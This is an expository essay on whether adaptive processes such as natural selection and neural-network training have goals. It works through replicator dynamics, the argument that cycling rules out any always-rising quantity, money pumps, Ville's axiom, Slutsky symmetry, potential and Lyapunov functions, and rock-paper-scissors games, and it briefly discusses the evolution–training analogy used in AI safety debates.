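# Potential functions, cycles and whether an adaptive process has a goal

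## What it means to ask whether a process has a goal

An adaptive process changes a system in small steps, and each step depends on how well the system's current members or settings perform. Natural selection is the best-known example. Organisms in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and variants whose bearers leave more offspring become more common. Training a neural network is another example. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them to bring the outputs closer to what the engineers want.

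People say that selection "aims at" fitness and that training "tries to" cut the error. Philosophers and biologists have argued since the 1940s about when such talk is literally true and when it is a figure of speech. One proposal offers a condition that could be checked mathematically, which is that a process has a goal only if there is some quantity that it always increases. Some adaptive processes meet this condition. Others cycle, as when each type in a population is replaced by the next until the first is again the most common.

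### Process, product and designer

Much confusion about goals comes from not saying what is supposed to have one. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the apparent purposefulness of living things. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the word let biologists keep attributing goals to organisms while dropping the old idea that evolution itself follows a plan. On this view, a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched has a goal even though the process that produced salmon has none.

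In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow pointed out that a machine does not automatically have its designer's purpose. People build clocks for a reason, for example, but a clock's movement has no final condition to reach. Makers design roulette wheels specifically to behave without purpose. But Rosenblueth and colleagues considered a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship to have a purpose of its own.

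The same distinction applies to training a network. The engineers may want a good translator, while the training procedure changes weights so as to lower a number. The finished network may or may not pursue a goal, and if it does, that goal may differ from the engineers'. Similarly, a dog breeder has a purpose that neither the individual dogs nor the change in the kennel's make-up need share, and wild populations have no breeder. The proposal about a rising quantity concerns only the process, meaning the change in the population or in the weights, so facts about what salmon or engineers want do not settle whether it is true.

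### Two tests that need no mind

A process has no intentions, so a test for whether it has a goal has to rely on what it does. The two classic tests, persistence and plasticity, come from Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in the 1970s. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain both with a homing torpedo. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance. If the noise of a passing pod of whales pulls the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. Plasticity is reaching the same end from many starting points, as the torpedo does whether it is launched from the south or from the west.

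Neither property needs anything like a mind. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* clearly describes an example that recurs in this literature, the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, and together these changes restore the level.

Lee and McShea turned the two tests into measurements, which they tried on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a source of heat. They score persistence by how much more likely than chance something is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They score plasticity by how much its path lengthens as it starts further away, compared with a straight path. They don't use arrival as the measure because, in one or two dimensions with no walls, even something wandering at random eventually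 reaches the goal.

These measurements also work outside physical space. A house with a thermostat moves along a scale of temperatures, and one can test whether it returns to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window. In principle, then, one can try the tests on a population or a set of weights, but somebody has to name the goal before measuring. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their measurements are for comparing systems that most people already regard as goal-directed, and that no score marks the point at which a system starts to have a goal.

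Rosenblueth and his co-authors had looked for the answer in negative feedback, a mechanism in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour whenever it would miss. The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where a plane would be by the time a shell got there. The predictor failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a commentary on the 1943 paper, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. This fits the torpedo well, but it fits less well where the goal does not exist, because a knight looking for the Holy Grail gets no signals from it.

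Okasha doubts that all the processes called goal-directed belong in one category. A tadpole turning into a frog, a body holding its temperature and a person writing an article all reach some end despite disturbances, but knowing how one of them works doesn't help explain the others. He suggests they may have in common only that they seem purposeful to human observers. He thinks the most promising way to keep the category is to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. That requirement would be hard for natural selection to meet, since nothing in a population seems to represent where the population is heading. Training is a less clear case, because its engineers do write down what counts as better, though usually not what the finished network should look like inside.

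### Whether evolution has a goal

Most biologists would readily say that evolution has no goal, and this is the standard textbook view. OpenStax's *Common misconceptions about evolution* describes evolution as "not goal directed" and explains that species adapt to a changing environment rather than getting better over time. Okasha agrees that the process has no goal but accepts that organisms behave in goal-directed ways.

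Daniel McShea, the biologist who worked with Lee on the measurements, has argued the opposite about large-scale evolution. One of his examples is the white-throated rail, a bird that reached Aldabra from Madagascar and lost the ability to fly there. The sea later covered the island and wiped out the flightless birds. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again, and their descendants also lost flight. McShea counts this as plasticity in a lineage, and he holds that the surroundings guide a lineage much as the sound of the ship guides the torpedo.

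Part of this dispute is about words. The textbook denials are mostly about foresight, intention and inevitability, and McShea agrees that evolution involves none of these. But tracking a changing environment does not seem like a reason to deny that evolution has a goal, since a torpedo following a moving ship is tracking too. If the textbooks are right that evolution has no goal, there must be another reason, and one possible reason is that it has no uphill direction.

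### A process as a set of arrows

To check whether a process always increases some quantity, we need a way to describe the process, beginning with its state space, the set of all conditions it can be in. For example, if a population has three types, A, B and C, and we track only their shares, we can represent its state at any moment as a point on a triangle, because the shares add up to one. At corner A everyone is type A, along the opposite side there are no As, and at the centre each type makes up a third of the population.

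The process then assigns every point an arrow that gives the direction and speed of change in the mix. Following the arrows from a starting point traces a path.

For natural selection the standard source of arrows is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, its fitness $f_i$ is the average rate at which its members multiply, and $\bar f$ is the mean fitness of the whole population. A type's share changes in proportion to the difference between its fitness and the mean, so it grows when the type does better than average and shrinks when it does worse.

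Suppose A has half the population, B three tenths and C one fifth, with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3. Mean fitness is then

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7$$

and the arrow at that point has these components:

- A: $0.5 \times (1 - 1.7) = -0.35$
- B: $0.3 \times (2 - 1.7) = +0.09$
- C: $0.2 \times (3 - 1.7) = +0.26$

The rates of change in the three shares sum to zero because one type can gain share only if another loses it. After 0.1 units of time, the shares of A, B and C are roughly 0.465, 0.309 and 0.226. B is growing for now only because A, which is less fit, is still common. B's fitness stays at 2, so B starts to shrink too once the spread of C raises mean fitness above 2. The path ends at corner C, where the whole population is C.

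With these fitnesses the population passes both tests, within limits. If some of the Cs are killed, their share recovers. The path ends at the same corner from any starting mix that includes at least a few Cs. Without any Cs it ends at corner B, because the equation has no mutation and a type with a share of zero stays at zero. The equation also leaves out chance, which can matter a great deal in small populations.

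Fitness often depends on how common the types in the population are, which is called frequency-dependent selection. Suppose each type's fitness is 2 minus its own share, so that it does better when it is rare. At the same starting point the three fitnesses are now 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8, the mean is 1.62, and the arrow is −0.06 for A, +0.024 for B and +0.036 for C. This arrow points towards the middle of the triangle. At the centre the three fitnesses are equal and the arrow has no length, so the population stays there. Selection still acts at the centre, in the sense that it would undo any small disturbance.

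The same equation can take a population to a corner of the triangle or to its centre, depending on what we put in for fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* points out that many of the models biologists use for the simple spread of a trait also produce cycles with other values. The population then moves round the triangle and has no resting point to move towards.

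Training a network fits the same picture on a much larger scale. The state space has one dimension for every weight, so it can have billions of dimensions. The loss function is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, such as the average error of the network's predictions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes small steps down the slope of the loss. It estimates that slope from a random sample of the data, so individual steps scatter around the true downhill direction. Going down rather than up is only a convention, because reducing the loss is the same as increasing its negative.

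### The question in plain form

We can picture the triangle as a landscape, with a height at every point. The height might be mean fitness, closeness to some final mix, or a quantity that nobody has named. For the torpedo, the obvious choice is closeness to the ship, which increases as the torpedo approaches, except when it occasionally turns to follow a whale. Wiener's account of purpose more or less assumes such a height.

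Rosenblueth and his colleagues denied that a clock has a purpose of its own because its movement has no final condition. But if you knock the pendulum of a working clock, it settles back into its regular swing, and it reaches that swing from many different first pushes. This looks a lot like persistence and plasticity, with a repeating motion in place of an end point. Bedau notes that some states of equilibrium consist of regular cyclic motion, though he would not call a pendulum goal-directed on that account. A population that cycles may be in much the same position as the clock, which raises the question of whether a process must always move uphill on some function to have a goal.

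## The argument that a process which cycles has no goal

The main argument for answering yes is about rankings, and it doesn't need numbers:

1. A goal ranks the states of a process as nearer to the goal or farther from it.
2. A process that has the goal moves, when nothing disturbs it, to states that rank higher.
3. A process that returned to an earlier state would therefore have to rank that state above itself.
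4. Nothing ranks above itself, so a process that cycles has no goal over the states it cycles through.

Suppose a population goes from mostly A to mostly B, then to mostly C, and then back to exactly the mix it started with. If we write $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ for these mixes and $\succ$ for "ranks higher than", premise 2 requires

$$s_B \succ s_A, \qquad s_C \succ s_B, \qquad s_A \succ s_C$$

Rankings are transitive, so if X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, then X ranks above Z. Here $s_C$ ranks above $s_B$, which ranks above $s_A$, so $s_C$ must rank above $s_A$. But the population's return to its starting mix requires $s_A$ to rank above $s_C$, which is a contradiction. A loop with more stages leads to the same contradiction.

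The logic is valid even if we don't know what the goal might be, because a single cycle rules out every quantity that the process might always increase.

The conclusion is narrower than it may look, though. We could rank the states of a clock's pendulum by how close they are to its regular swing, and all the states on that swing would tie for the top. The pendulum could still have the goal of reaching its regular swing. The argument only rules out a goal of making progress along it. The argument also implies nothing about processes that never cycle. A boulder rolling downhill doesn't come back up, but few people would say it has a goal.

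Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1 or premise 2, or deny that the process returned to the same state. A night watchman who walks the same round every hour seems to have a goal, and critics of premise 1 would say his goal is to keep making the round, which doesn't rank any point on it above another. Critics of premise 2 might point to a torpedo chasing a ship that sails in circles at the torpedo's own speed. The torpedo never gets any closer, and both keep returning to the same positions, but Rosenblueth and his colleagues would presumably still say the torpedo has a purpose. Critics can also deny that the process returned to the same state by including more in the state, such as the date and time in the watchman's case, so that it never repeats.

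### Preferences that go round in circles

Much of premise 1's appeal comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The ordering of numbers is transitive, so somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't have a utility function. If having a goal means having something like a utility function, premise 1 follows.

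Cyclic preferences can arise in ordinary ways. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether rationality requires people to maximise expected utility, gives the example of somebody choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They can't taste a difference of one lump, and in that case they prefer less sugar. But they can taste a difference of two lumps, and they have a sweet tooth. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

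The standard argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. In the book's main example, set in 1955, an academic has an offer of a full professorship at \$5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at \$5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at \$6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, since each gives more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The dean charges \$20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A. The academic now has the original contract and \$60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

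An obvious objection is that the academic should see this coming. Suppose the first two swaps are free, only the last one costs money, and the academic knows all of this in advance. Accepting B would lead to paying to get A back, and the academic prefers C to that, so they take C and stop. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight defeats this version, but gives another that works on people who plan ahead. In terms of the contracts, the dean makes up to three offers, and the discussion ends as soon as the academic accepts one:

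- keep A for a fee of \$20
- swap A for B at no charge
- swap A for C at no charge

Someone who refused all three offers would keep A for free. But the academic knows that they would accept C if they reached the last offer, so refusing B means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B, and refusing to pay the fee therefore means getting B. They prefer A to B even after paying the fee, so they pay \$20 to keep a contract they already had.

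Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rational preferences have to be transitive only in some cases. Others might defend the academic by describing the outcomes more finely, since "A, having paid for it when I could have kept it for free" is arguably a different outcome from "A for \$20". *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if people could divide outcomes however they liked, no sequence of choices would ever count as irrational. The book treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them, and as different otherwise.

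We need a similar rule for the watchman, who never returns to the same date. A reasonable rule for processes would be to count something as part of the state only if it affects where the process goes next. In the replicator equation, if fitness depends only on the shares of the types, the date makes no difference, so a population that returns to the same shares has returned to the same state.

I doubt the rest of the money pump argument applies to adaptive processes. The academic loses \$60, but a population that goes from A to B to C and back to A loses no money and ends with the mix it started with. Even if the argument shows that a person shouldn't have cyclic preferences, it doesn't show that a process needs a ranking to have a goal.

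### When small improvements add up to one function

In economics, a closer parallel to an adaptive process is a consumer who makes a series of small trades without looking ahead. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) formalizes how economists thought about consumers before utility functions were adopted in the late nineteenth century. In this model, consumers know how much they would value a little more of each good, given what they have now, and they keep trading as long as the ratios between those values differ from the ratios between market prices.

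Let $x$ be the consumer's current bundle of goods and $g(x)$ the list of values they put on a little more of each good. A small trade in direction $v$ is an improvement if $g(x)\cdot v > 0$, which means that what they gain is worth more to them than what they give up. The question is whether a series of such improvements can ever lead back to the bundle they started with. That would be a closed path $x(t)$, running from time 0 to time $T$, with

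$$g(x(t))\cdot \dot{x}(t) > 0$$

all the way round, where $\dot{x}$ is the direction of travel. Ville's axiom, which the mathematician Jean Ville introduced in 1946, says that there are no such paths.

If the consumer's values come from a smooth utility function $u$, the axiom has to hold. If a loop violated it, utility would rise all the way round, so $u(x(0)) < u(x(T))$. But the path ends where it began, so the two sides are equal. This is the four-line argument with bundles in place of states.

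Hosoya also proves the converse for these consumers, that if no loop of constant improvement exists, then there is a function that every improving trade increases. In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson called a consumer with such a loop "easily cheated", because a series of trades that each look acceptable can leave them with less of everything.

The comparison with a population is inexact because a consumer can usually choose between many improving trades, while a population has only one arrow at each state. A population might therefore not cycle even if a consumer whose values matched the same arrows could find a loop of improving trades.

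Economists can't observe a consumer's values directly, but they can observe how demand responds to prices. The Slutsky matrix records these responses. Its entry for goods $l$ and $k$ is

$$s_{lk} = \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial p_k} + \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial w}\,x_k$$

where $x_l$ is the demand for good $l$, $p_k$ is the price of good $k$ and $w$ is the consumer's wealth. The second term compensates the consumer for the price rise, so that they can still just afford what they bought before. The matrix is symmetric if $s_{lk} = s_{kl}$ for every pair of goods. For example, a small compensated rise in the price of coffee has to change the demand for tea by as much as the same rise in the price of tea changes the demand for coffee.

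It isn't obvious why Slutsky symmetry is connected to maximising a function, and Samuelson himself found the connection somewhat mysterious. Aguiar and Serrano (2022) explain it in *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry*. Prices can move from one set of values to another in different orders, and symmetry holds exactly when the compensation the consumer needs doesn't depend on the order. Similarly, every route between two points on a hill has the same net change in height. Symmetry can fail if a consumer notices changes in some prices more than in others.

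A symmetric Slutsky matrix isn't enough to ensure that demand maximises one function. In one of Hosoya's examples, a consumer values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it they already have. The function $u = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ rises with every improving trade. If both prices are 1 and the consumer has 2 to spend, they have no reason to trade once they have one unit of each good, where $u$ is 1. But with 1.5 units of one and 0.5 of the other, $u$ is 1.25. Trading stops at the bundle with the lowest $u$ of all those that use up their money. To rule this out, the matrix must also be negative semidefinite, which implies that a compensated rise in a good's price never increases demand for it.

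Hosoya shows that Ville's axiom always holds with two goods. With three or more, it is very demanding, because an arbitrarily small change to values that satisfy it can produce values that don't. It is therefore a strong assumption, at least mathematically, that a single function lies behind many small improvements, and the fact that each step looks like progress isn't enough to justify it.

### Cycles in arguments about evolution and AI

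Biologists have a version of the same test. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, ask when maximising a single function of organisms' traits predicts the outcome of evolution, whatever the constraints on those traits. They start from whether one type can invade another, meaning that a few mutants of the first type can spread in a population of the second. If Y can invade X, Z can invade Y and X can invade Z, that single cycle is enough to rule out such a function.

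They also warn that once we know where evolution ends up in a model, we can always choose a function that peaks there, but this function tells us nothing new.

Some bacteria seem to cycle in this way. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote can displace one that makes neither. A strain that makes only the antidote then does better still, because making the toxin slows growth. Once no strain makes the toxin, making the antidote slows growth without any benefit, and the strain that makes neither can return.

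The argument comes up in AI safety because researchers and others in the field often use evolution as an analogy for training. *Evolution*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts many of these discussions, describes evolution as having "a single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness. According to the analogy, selection for reproduction produced humans, who care about many other things and use contraception, so training an AI system on one objective might also produce a system that wants something else.

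Some critics of the analogy reply that evolution is not "conservative". In physics, a force is conservative if it comes from the slope of some landscape. A ball rolling on a landscape with friction eventually comes to rest, but a current in a circular channel can carry it round forever. The current's force can't come from a landscape, because no landscape could be downhill all the way round. These critics point to side-blotched lizards, whose most common throat colour changes in a repeating cycle. They argue that training on a fixed loss is different because the loss assigns a height to every setting of the weights.

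A separate criticism is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and isn't what selection aims at. Suppose a breeder keeps all their pale moths and half their dark ones, and every moth they keep leaves 100 offspring. The pale moths then have an average fitness of 100 and the dark ones 50. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and if they had preferred dark moths, the same calculation would have given dark moths the higher fitness. In England, soot from factories favoured dark peppered moths and cleaner air later favoured pale ones, and both changes count as "increasing fitness" even though they went in opposite directions.

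I don't think the peppered moths help the argument about cycles, because the soot came from outside the process and premise 2 only covers what a process does when nothing disturbs it. The bacteria are a better case, since their own success changes which strain does best.

Defenders of the analogy also reply that the breeder chooses a colour and that choice determines the moths' fitness, whereas in the wild a colour spreads when it helps moths to survive and reproduce. So survival and reproduction seem closer to what selection favours than any particular colour does.

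They also reply that shifting fitness has a close parallel in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, especially when it trains many agents together. If a system learns a game by playing against other learning systems, a tactic may earn rewards only until its opponents learn to defend against it. The critics answer that a game like Go always rewards the same kind of final position, whereas selection favours bacteria that make a toxin at one time and bacteria that don't at another.

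I find the parallel with many-agent training a fairly convincing objection to the contrast between evolution and AI. Whether the arrows follow a fixed landscape depends on how the process works, and some training could cycle too. But the parallel doesn't refute the four-line argument, because someone who accepts both premises can say that neither process has a goal over the states it cycles through.

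## Gradients, Lyapunov functions and conserved quantities

A walker can climb a hill by the steepest route, climb it at a slant, or walk around it without gaining height. Adaptive processes differ in the same ways, and a process that always increases some quantity could be either of the first two. We can tell the three apart by comparing the direction a process moves in at each state with the uphill direction there.

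Let $x$ be the state and $V(x)$ a height. The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how fast $V$ changes with each variable, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. In the most demanding case the arrow is the gradient:

$$\dot x = \nabla V(x)$$

$V$ is then a potential function, and it fixes both the direction and the speed of change. The height rises at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \nabla V\cdot\dot x = |\nabla V|^2$$

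which is positive except where the ground is level and the process rests.

A strict Lyapunov function $V$ has to rise whenever the process moves, but the process can move in any direction less than 90 degrees from straight uphill. Every potential function is a strict Lyapunov function, but not the other way round.

When $V$ is a constant of motion, the process moves at right angles to the slope of $V$, so it follows a contour line and $V$ never changes. We exclude functions that have the same value everywhere, such as $V = 7$, because they stay constant under any process.

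McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, put all three cases into one formula:

$$\dot x = L(x)\,\nabla V(x)$$

Here $L$ is a matrix that turns and stretches the slope, and it can vary from state to state. If $L$ is the identity matrix, it leaves the slope alone and $V$ is a potential. If $v\cdot Lv$ is positive for every non-zero $v$, then $L$ never turns the slope by as much as 90 degrees, and $V$ is a strict Lyapunov function. If $L$ is antisymmetric, meaning that $L_{ij} = -L_{ji}$, then $v\cdot Lv$ is always zero and $V$ is a constant of motion. They also show, under mild technical conditions, that any process with a strict Lyapunov function or a constant of motion can take this form. (They use functions that fall where the ones here rise, which only changes a sign.)

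A pendulum without friction keeps its energy constant, so it can swing forever. With friction, it loses energy except at each end of its swing, where it is still for an instant before it swings back. Energy is therefore only a weak Lyapunov function here, one that never increases but can stay constant while the process is still going.

By the four-line argument, a process with a potential or a strict Lyapunov function can't cycle. One with only a constant of motion can.

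Engineers and physicists often use "Lyapunov function" in a narrower sense. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025), for example, defines the function for one particular resting state. If such a function exists, the process stays close to that state after a small push, and if the function is strict, the process also returns there. A function that merely rises wherever the process moves guarantees neither, and the process may not settle anywhere.

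### How to test for a potential

Suppose somebody gives us the arrows $F(x)$ and asks whether they come from a potential. We can check without guessing what $V$ might be. If $F_i = \partial V/\partial x_i$, then $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$ is a second derivative of $V$, and the order in which we take second derivatives makes no difference. So for every pair of variables we need

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

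These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix, and the test is whether this matrix is symmetric. Slutsky symmetry is a closely related test for a consumer's demand.

McLachlan and colleagues give an example that fails the test but still has a rising quantity:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_2 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2^3$$

The derivative of the first arrow component with respect to $x_2$ is $-1$, and that of the second with respect to $x_1$ is $+1$. These differ, so there is no potential. But the function $V = -(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which is higher the closer the state is to the origin, rises at the rate $2(x_1^4 + x_2^4)$. This rate is positive everywhere except the origin, so the process keeps getting closer to the origin as it spirals in.

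If the state space has no holes, any flow that passes the test has a potential. Water circulating round a pillar can pass the test at every point and still have no potential, because the place where the test would fail is inside the pillar. The triangle of population shares has no holes, so passing the test is enough there.

### Why "steepest" depends on how we measure distance

The steepest direction is the one that gains the most height for a step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* with a mountaineer who has a slanted map. The mountaineer draws a route at right angles to the contour lines, which would be the steepest route on an ordinary map. The slanted map distorts angles, so the route still goes uphill but isn't the steepest.

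On a mountain there is a correct map. But if one variable is a voltage and another is a probability, it isn't clear how many volts are as "far" as a change of 0.1 in the probability. We have to supply a metric, a rule for the length of a small step, which we can write as a symmetric matrix $G(x)$. The squared length of a step $z$ is $z\cdot Gz$, and the gradient becomes

$$\operatorname{grad} V = G^{-1}\nabla V$$

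With ordinary distance $G$ is the identity, and we get back the plain list of derivatives.

The choice of metric has caused disagreements. Surace and colleagues describe a 2007 rule for how a neuron adjusts its own sensitivity, which was derived by gradient descent on a cost function. A 2013 paper used gradient descent on the same cost function with a different metric and predicted different changes.

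For populations the usual choice is the Shahshahani metric. It gives a small change $z$ in the shares the squared length

$$\|z\|_x^2 = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{x_i}$$

The same change in a type's share therefore counts as longer when the type is rare. A gain of one tenth of a percentage point is about seven times as long for a type with 1% of the population as for one with 50%.

The replicator equation follows from this metric. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, treat squared length as a cost of motion. At each state they choose the change $z$ that maximises

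$$\sum_i f_i z_i - \tfrac12\|z\|_x^2$$

where $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$ and the changes must sum to zero. The first term rewards moving towards fitter types, and the second penalises moving far. With the Shahshahani metric the best choice is $z_i = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, which is the replicator equation. With ordinary distance it is each type's fitness minus the plain average over types, whatever their shares.

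For the earlier population, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fixed fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3, the replicator arrow was $(-0.35,\ +0.09,\ +0.26)$. With ordinary distance, the arrow is $(-1,\ 0,\ +1)$. Each is the steepest way to raise mean fitness by its own measure of distance, but B's share grows along the first arrow and stays constant along the second.

The Shahshahani arrow makes more biological sense, because a type with few members has few offspring and can't add to its share as fast as a common one. Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, also gives a statistical argument for the metric. It is the same as the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to measure how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. But Surace and colleagues point out that a metric's mathematical virtues are no reason to expect it in nature. For the replicator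 equation, the biological argument is the better one.

The freedom to choose a metric is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a potential as the sign of a goal. Surace and colleagues show that if a process has a smooth strict Lyapunov function, we can always construct a metric that makes the function a potential away from the process's resting states. We define the metric so that the arrow at each point is at right angles to the function's contour lines and its length matches the function's steepness. Under this metric, the spiral from McLachlan and colleagues is the steepest route to the centre everywhere except at the centre itself.

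Such constructions can arise naturally from the problem itself. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) studies a method for minimising the difference between two bowl-shaped functions. The method follows the steepest slope if we measure distance by the curvature of one of the bowls, though not if we measure it in the ordinary way. In general, several metrics may work, as *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) shows for networks whose members move towards agreement.

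Saying that a process has a potential means little until someone has fixed the metric, preferably before looking at the vector field. A strict Lyapunov function doesn't have this problem, because whether $V$ rises along a path doesn't depend on the metric.

### The test for three types

In many models fitness comes from meetings between pairs. Let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff to type $i$ when it meets type $j$. If members meet at random, the fitness of type $i$ is its average payoff:

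$$f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

The Shahshahani metric lets us apply the symmetry test to these fitnesses instead of to the arrows. The test then seems to require $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$, which means that two players who meet always get the same payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call this a partnership game, and its potential is half the mean fitness.

But that is stricter than necessary. Suppose everybody who meets a type B gets a bonus of 5. This raises every type's fitness by the same amount, so it doesn't change any of the arrows, even though it can make the payoff matrix asymmetric. What we need is a test that ignores bonuses of this kind. For three types it is

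$$a_{12} + a_{23} + a_{31} = a_{21} + a_{32} + a_{13}$$

A bonus for meeting type 2 adds the same amount to $a_{12}$ on the left and $a_{32}$ on the right, so it cancels. We can also write the condition as

$$(a_{12} - a_{21}) + (a_{23} - a_{32}) + (a_{31} - a_{13}) = 0$$

Each bracket is the advantage one type has over another when the two meet, and the test is whether these advantages cancel around the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. With more than three types, every set of three must pass the test. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a more general version for payoffs that don't come from pairwise meetings.

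In the earlier example of frequency-dependent selection, each type's fitness was 2 minus its own share. This corresponds to a payoff of 1 for meeting one's own type and 2 for meeting any other. Both sides of the test equal 6, so the population has a potential, which we can write as

$$V = 2 - \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)$$

It is highest at the centre of the triangle, where the population ends up. Frequency-dependent selection can therefore have a potential, even though each type's fitness keeps changing.

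### Rock-paper-scissors

Now take a population whose members play rock, paper or scissors. A tie pays 0, a win pays $w$ and a loss pays $-l$, where $w$ and $l$ are both positive. If rock is type 1, paper type 2 and scissors type 3, the payoff matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -l & w\\ w & 0 & -l\\ -l & w & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand side of the test is $-3l$ and the right-hand side is $3w$. They differ by $3(w + l)$, which is never zero, so no choice of payoffs gives this game a potential under the Shahshahani metric.

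There may still be something that rises, and Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, finds it by looking at the product of the three shares. Let

$$P = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad s = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1$$

$P$ is zero if any type is missing and has its highest value, 1/27, when the three are equally common. The fitnesses are

$$f_1 = wx_3 - lx_2, \qquad f_2 = wx_1 - lx_3, \qquad f_3 = wx_2 - lx_1$$

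If we multiply each fitness by the type's share and add them up, every pair of types contributes one win and one loss, so mean fitness is

$$\bar f = (w - l)\,s$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and by the replicator equation $\ln x_i$ changes at the rate $f_i - \bar f$. So

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln P = f_1 + f_2 + f_3 - 3\bar f$$

The three fitnesses add up to $(w - l)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, which is just $w - l$ because the shares sum to one. This leaves

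$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln P = (w - l)(1 - 3s)$$

The last bracket can't be negative, because

$$1 - 3s = \tfrac12\left[(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2 + (x_3 - x_1)^2\right]$$

It is zero only when all three shares are equal. As long as all three types are present, then, the sign of $w - l$ settles what happens:

- If a win is worth more than a loss costs ($w > l$), $P$ rises until the three types are equally common. The population spirals in to the centre.
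- If they are equal ($w = l$), $P$ never changes. The population goes round the centre on a closed loop and returns exactly to its starting mix.
- If a loss costs more than a win is worth ($w < l$), $P$ falls. The population spirals out towards the edges of the triangle.

In the first case $\ln P$ is a strict Lyapunov function, and in the last case $-\ln P$ is one. When $w = l$, there is only a constant of motion. A quantity therefore rises steadily in two of the three cases, even though none of them has a potential.

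When $w > l$, a specially chosen metric could make $\ln P$ a potential away from the centre, but not at the centre. Under any smooth metric, a process that follows a gradient moves in or out near a resting state along straight lines or gentle curves, without circling it. This population does circle the centre. With $w = 2$ and $l = 1$, a population near the centre completes a lap about every 7.3 units of time, and each lap reduces its distance from the centre to about 30% of what it was.

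When $w < l$, no mix recurs exactly, so the four-line argument against cycling processes doesn't apply. But the population still goes from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back to mostly rock. Sigmund describes how it lingers near one corner, moves quickly to the next and lingers there even longer. Meanwhile, $-\ln P$ rises without limit. It seems odd to say that this population has a goal and the one with $w = l$ doesn't, when both go through the same sequence.

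Biologists have found rock-paper-scissors relationships in nature, most famously in side-blotched lizards, though real payoffs are rarely so symmetrical. Constants of motion also exist in a wider class of games. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows that every harmonic game has one. A harmonic game is what remains of a game after we remove the part that a potential can account for.

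### Mean fitness can fall while something else rises

Mean fitness is the obvious candidate for what selection increases, so it's worth checking against $\ln P$. Take $w = 2$ and $l = 1$, so that the population is bound for the centre, and start with 80% rock, 2% paper and 18% scissors. Then

$$s = 0.016 + 0.0036 + 0.144 = 0.1636$$

and since $w - l = 1$, mean fitness is also about 0.164. The three types are doing as follows:

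| Type | Share | Fitness | Change in share per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.80 | 0.34 | +0.141 |
| Paper | 0.02 | 1.42 | +0.025 |
| Scissors | 0.18 | −0.76 | −0.166 |

Since the changes sum to zero, $s$ changes at the rate $-\sum_i x_i\dot x_i$, or about $-0.083$, so mean fitness is falling. At the same moment, $\ln P$ is rising at the rate $1 - 3(0.1636)$, or about 0.51.

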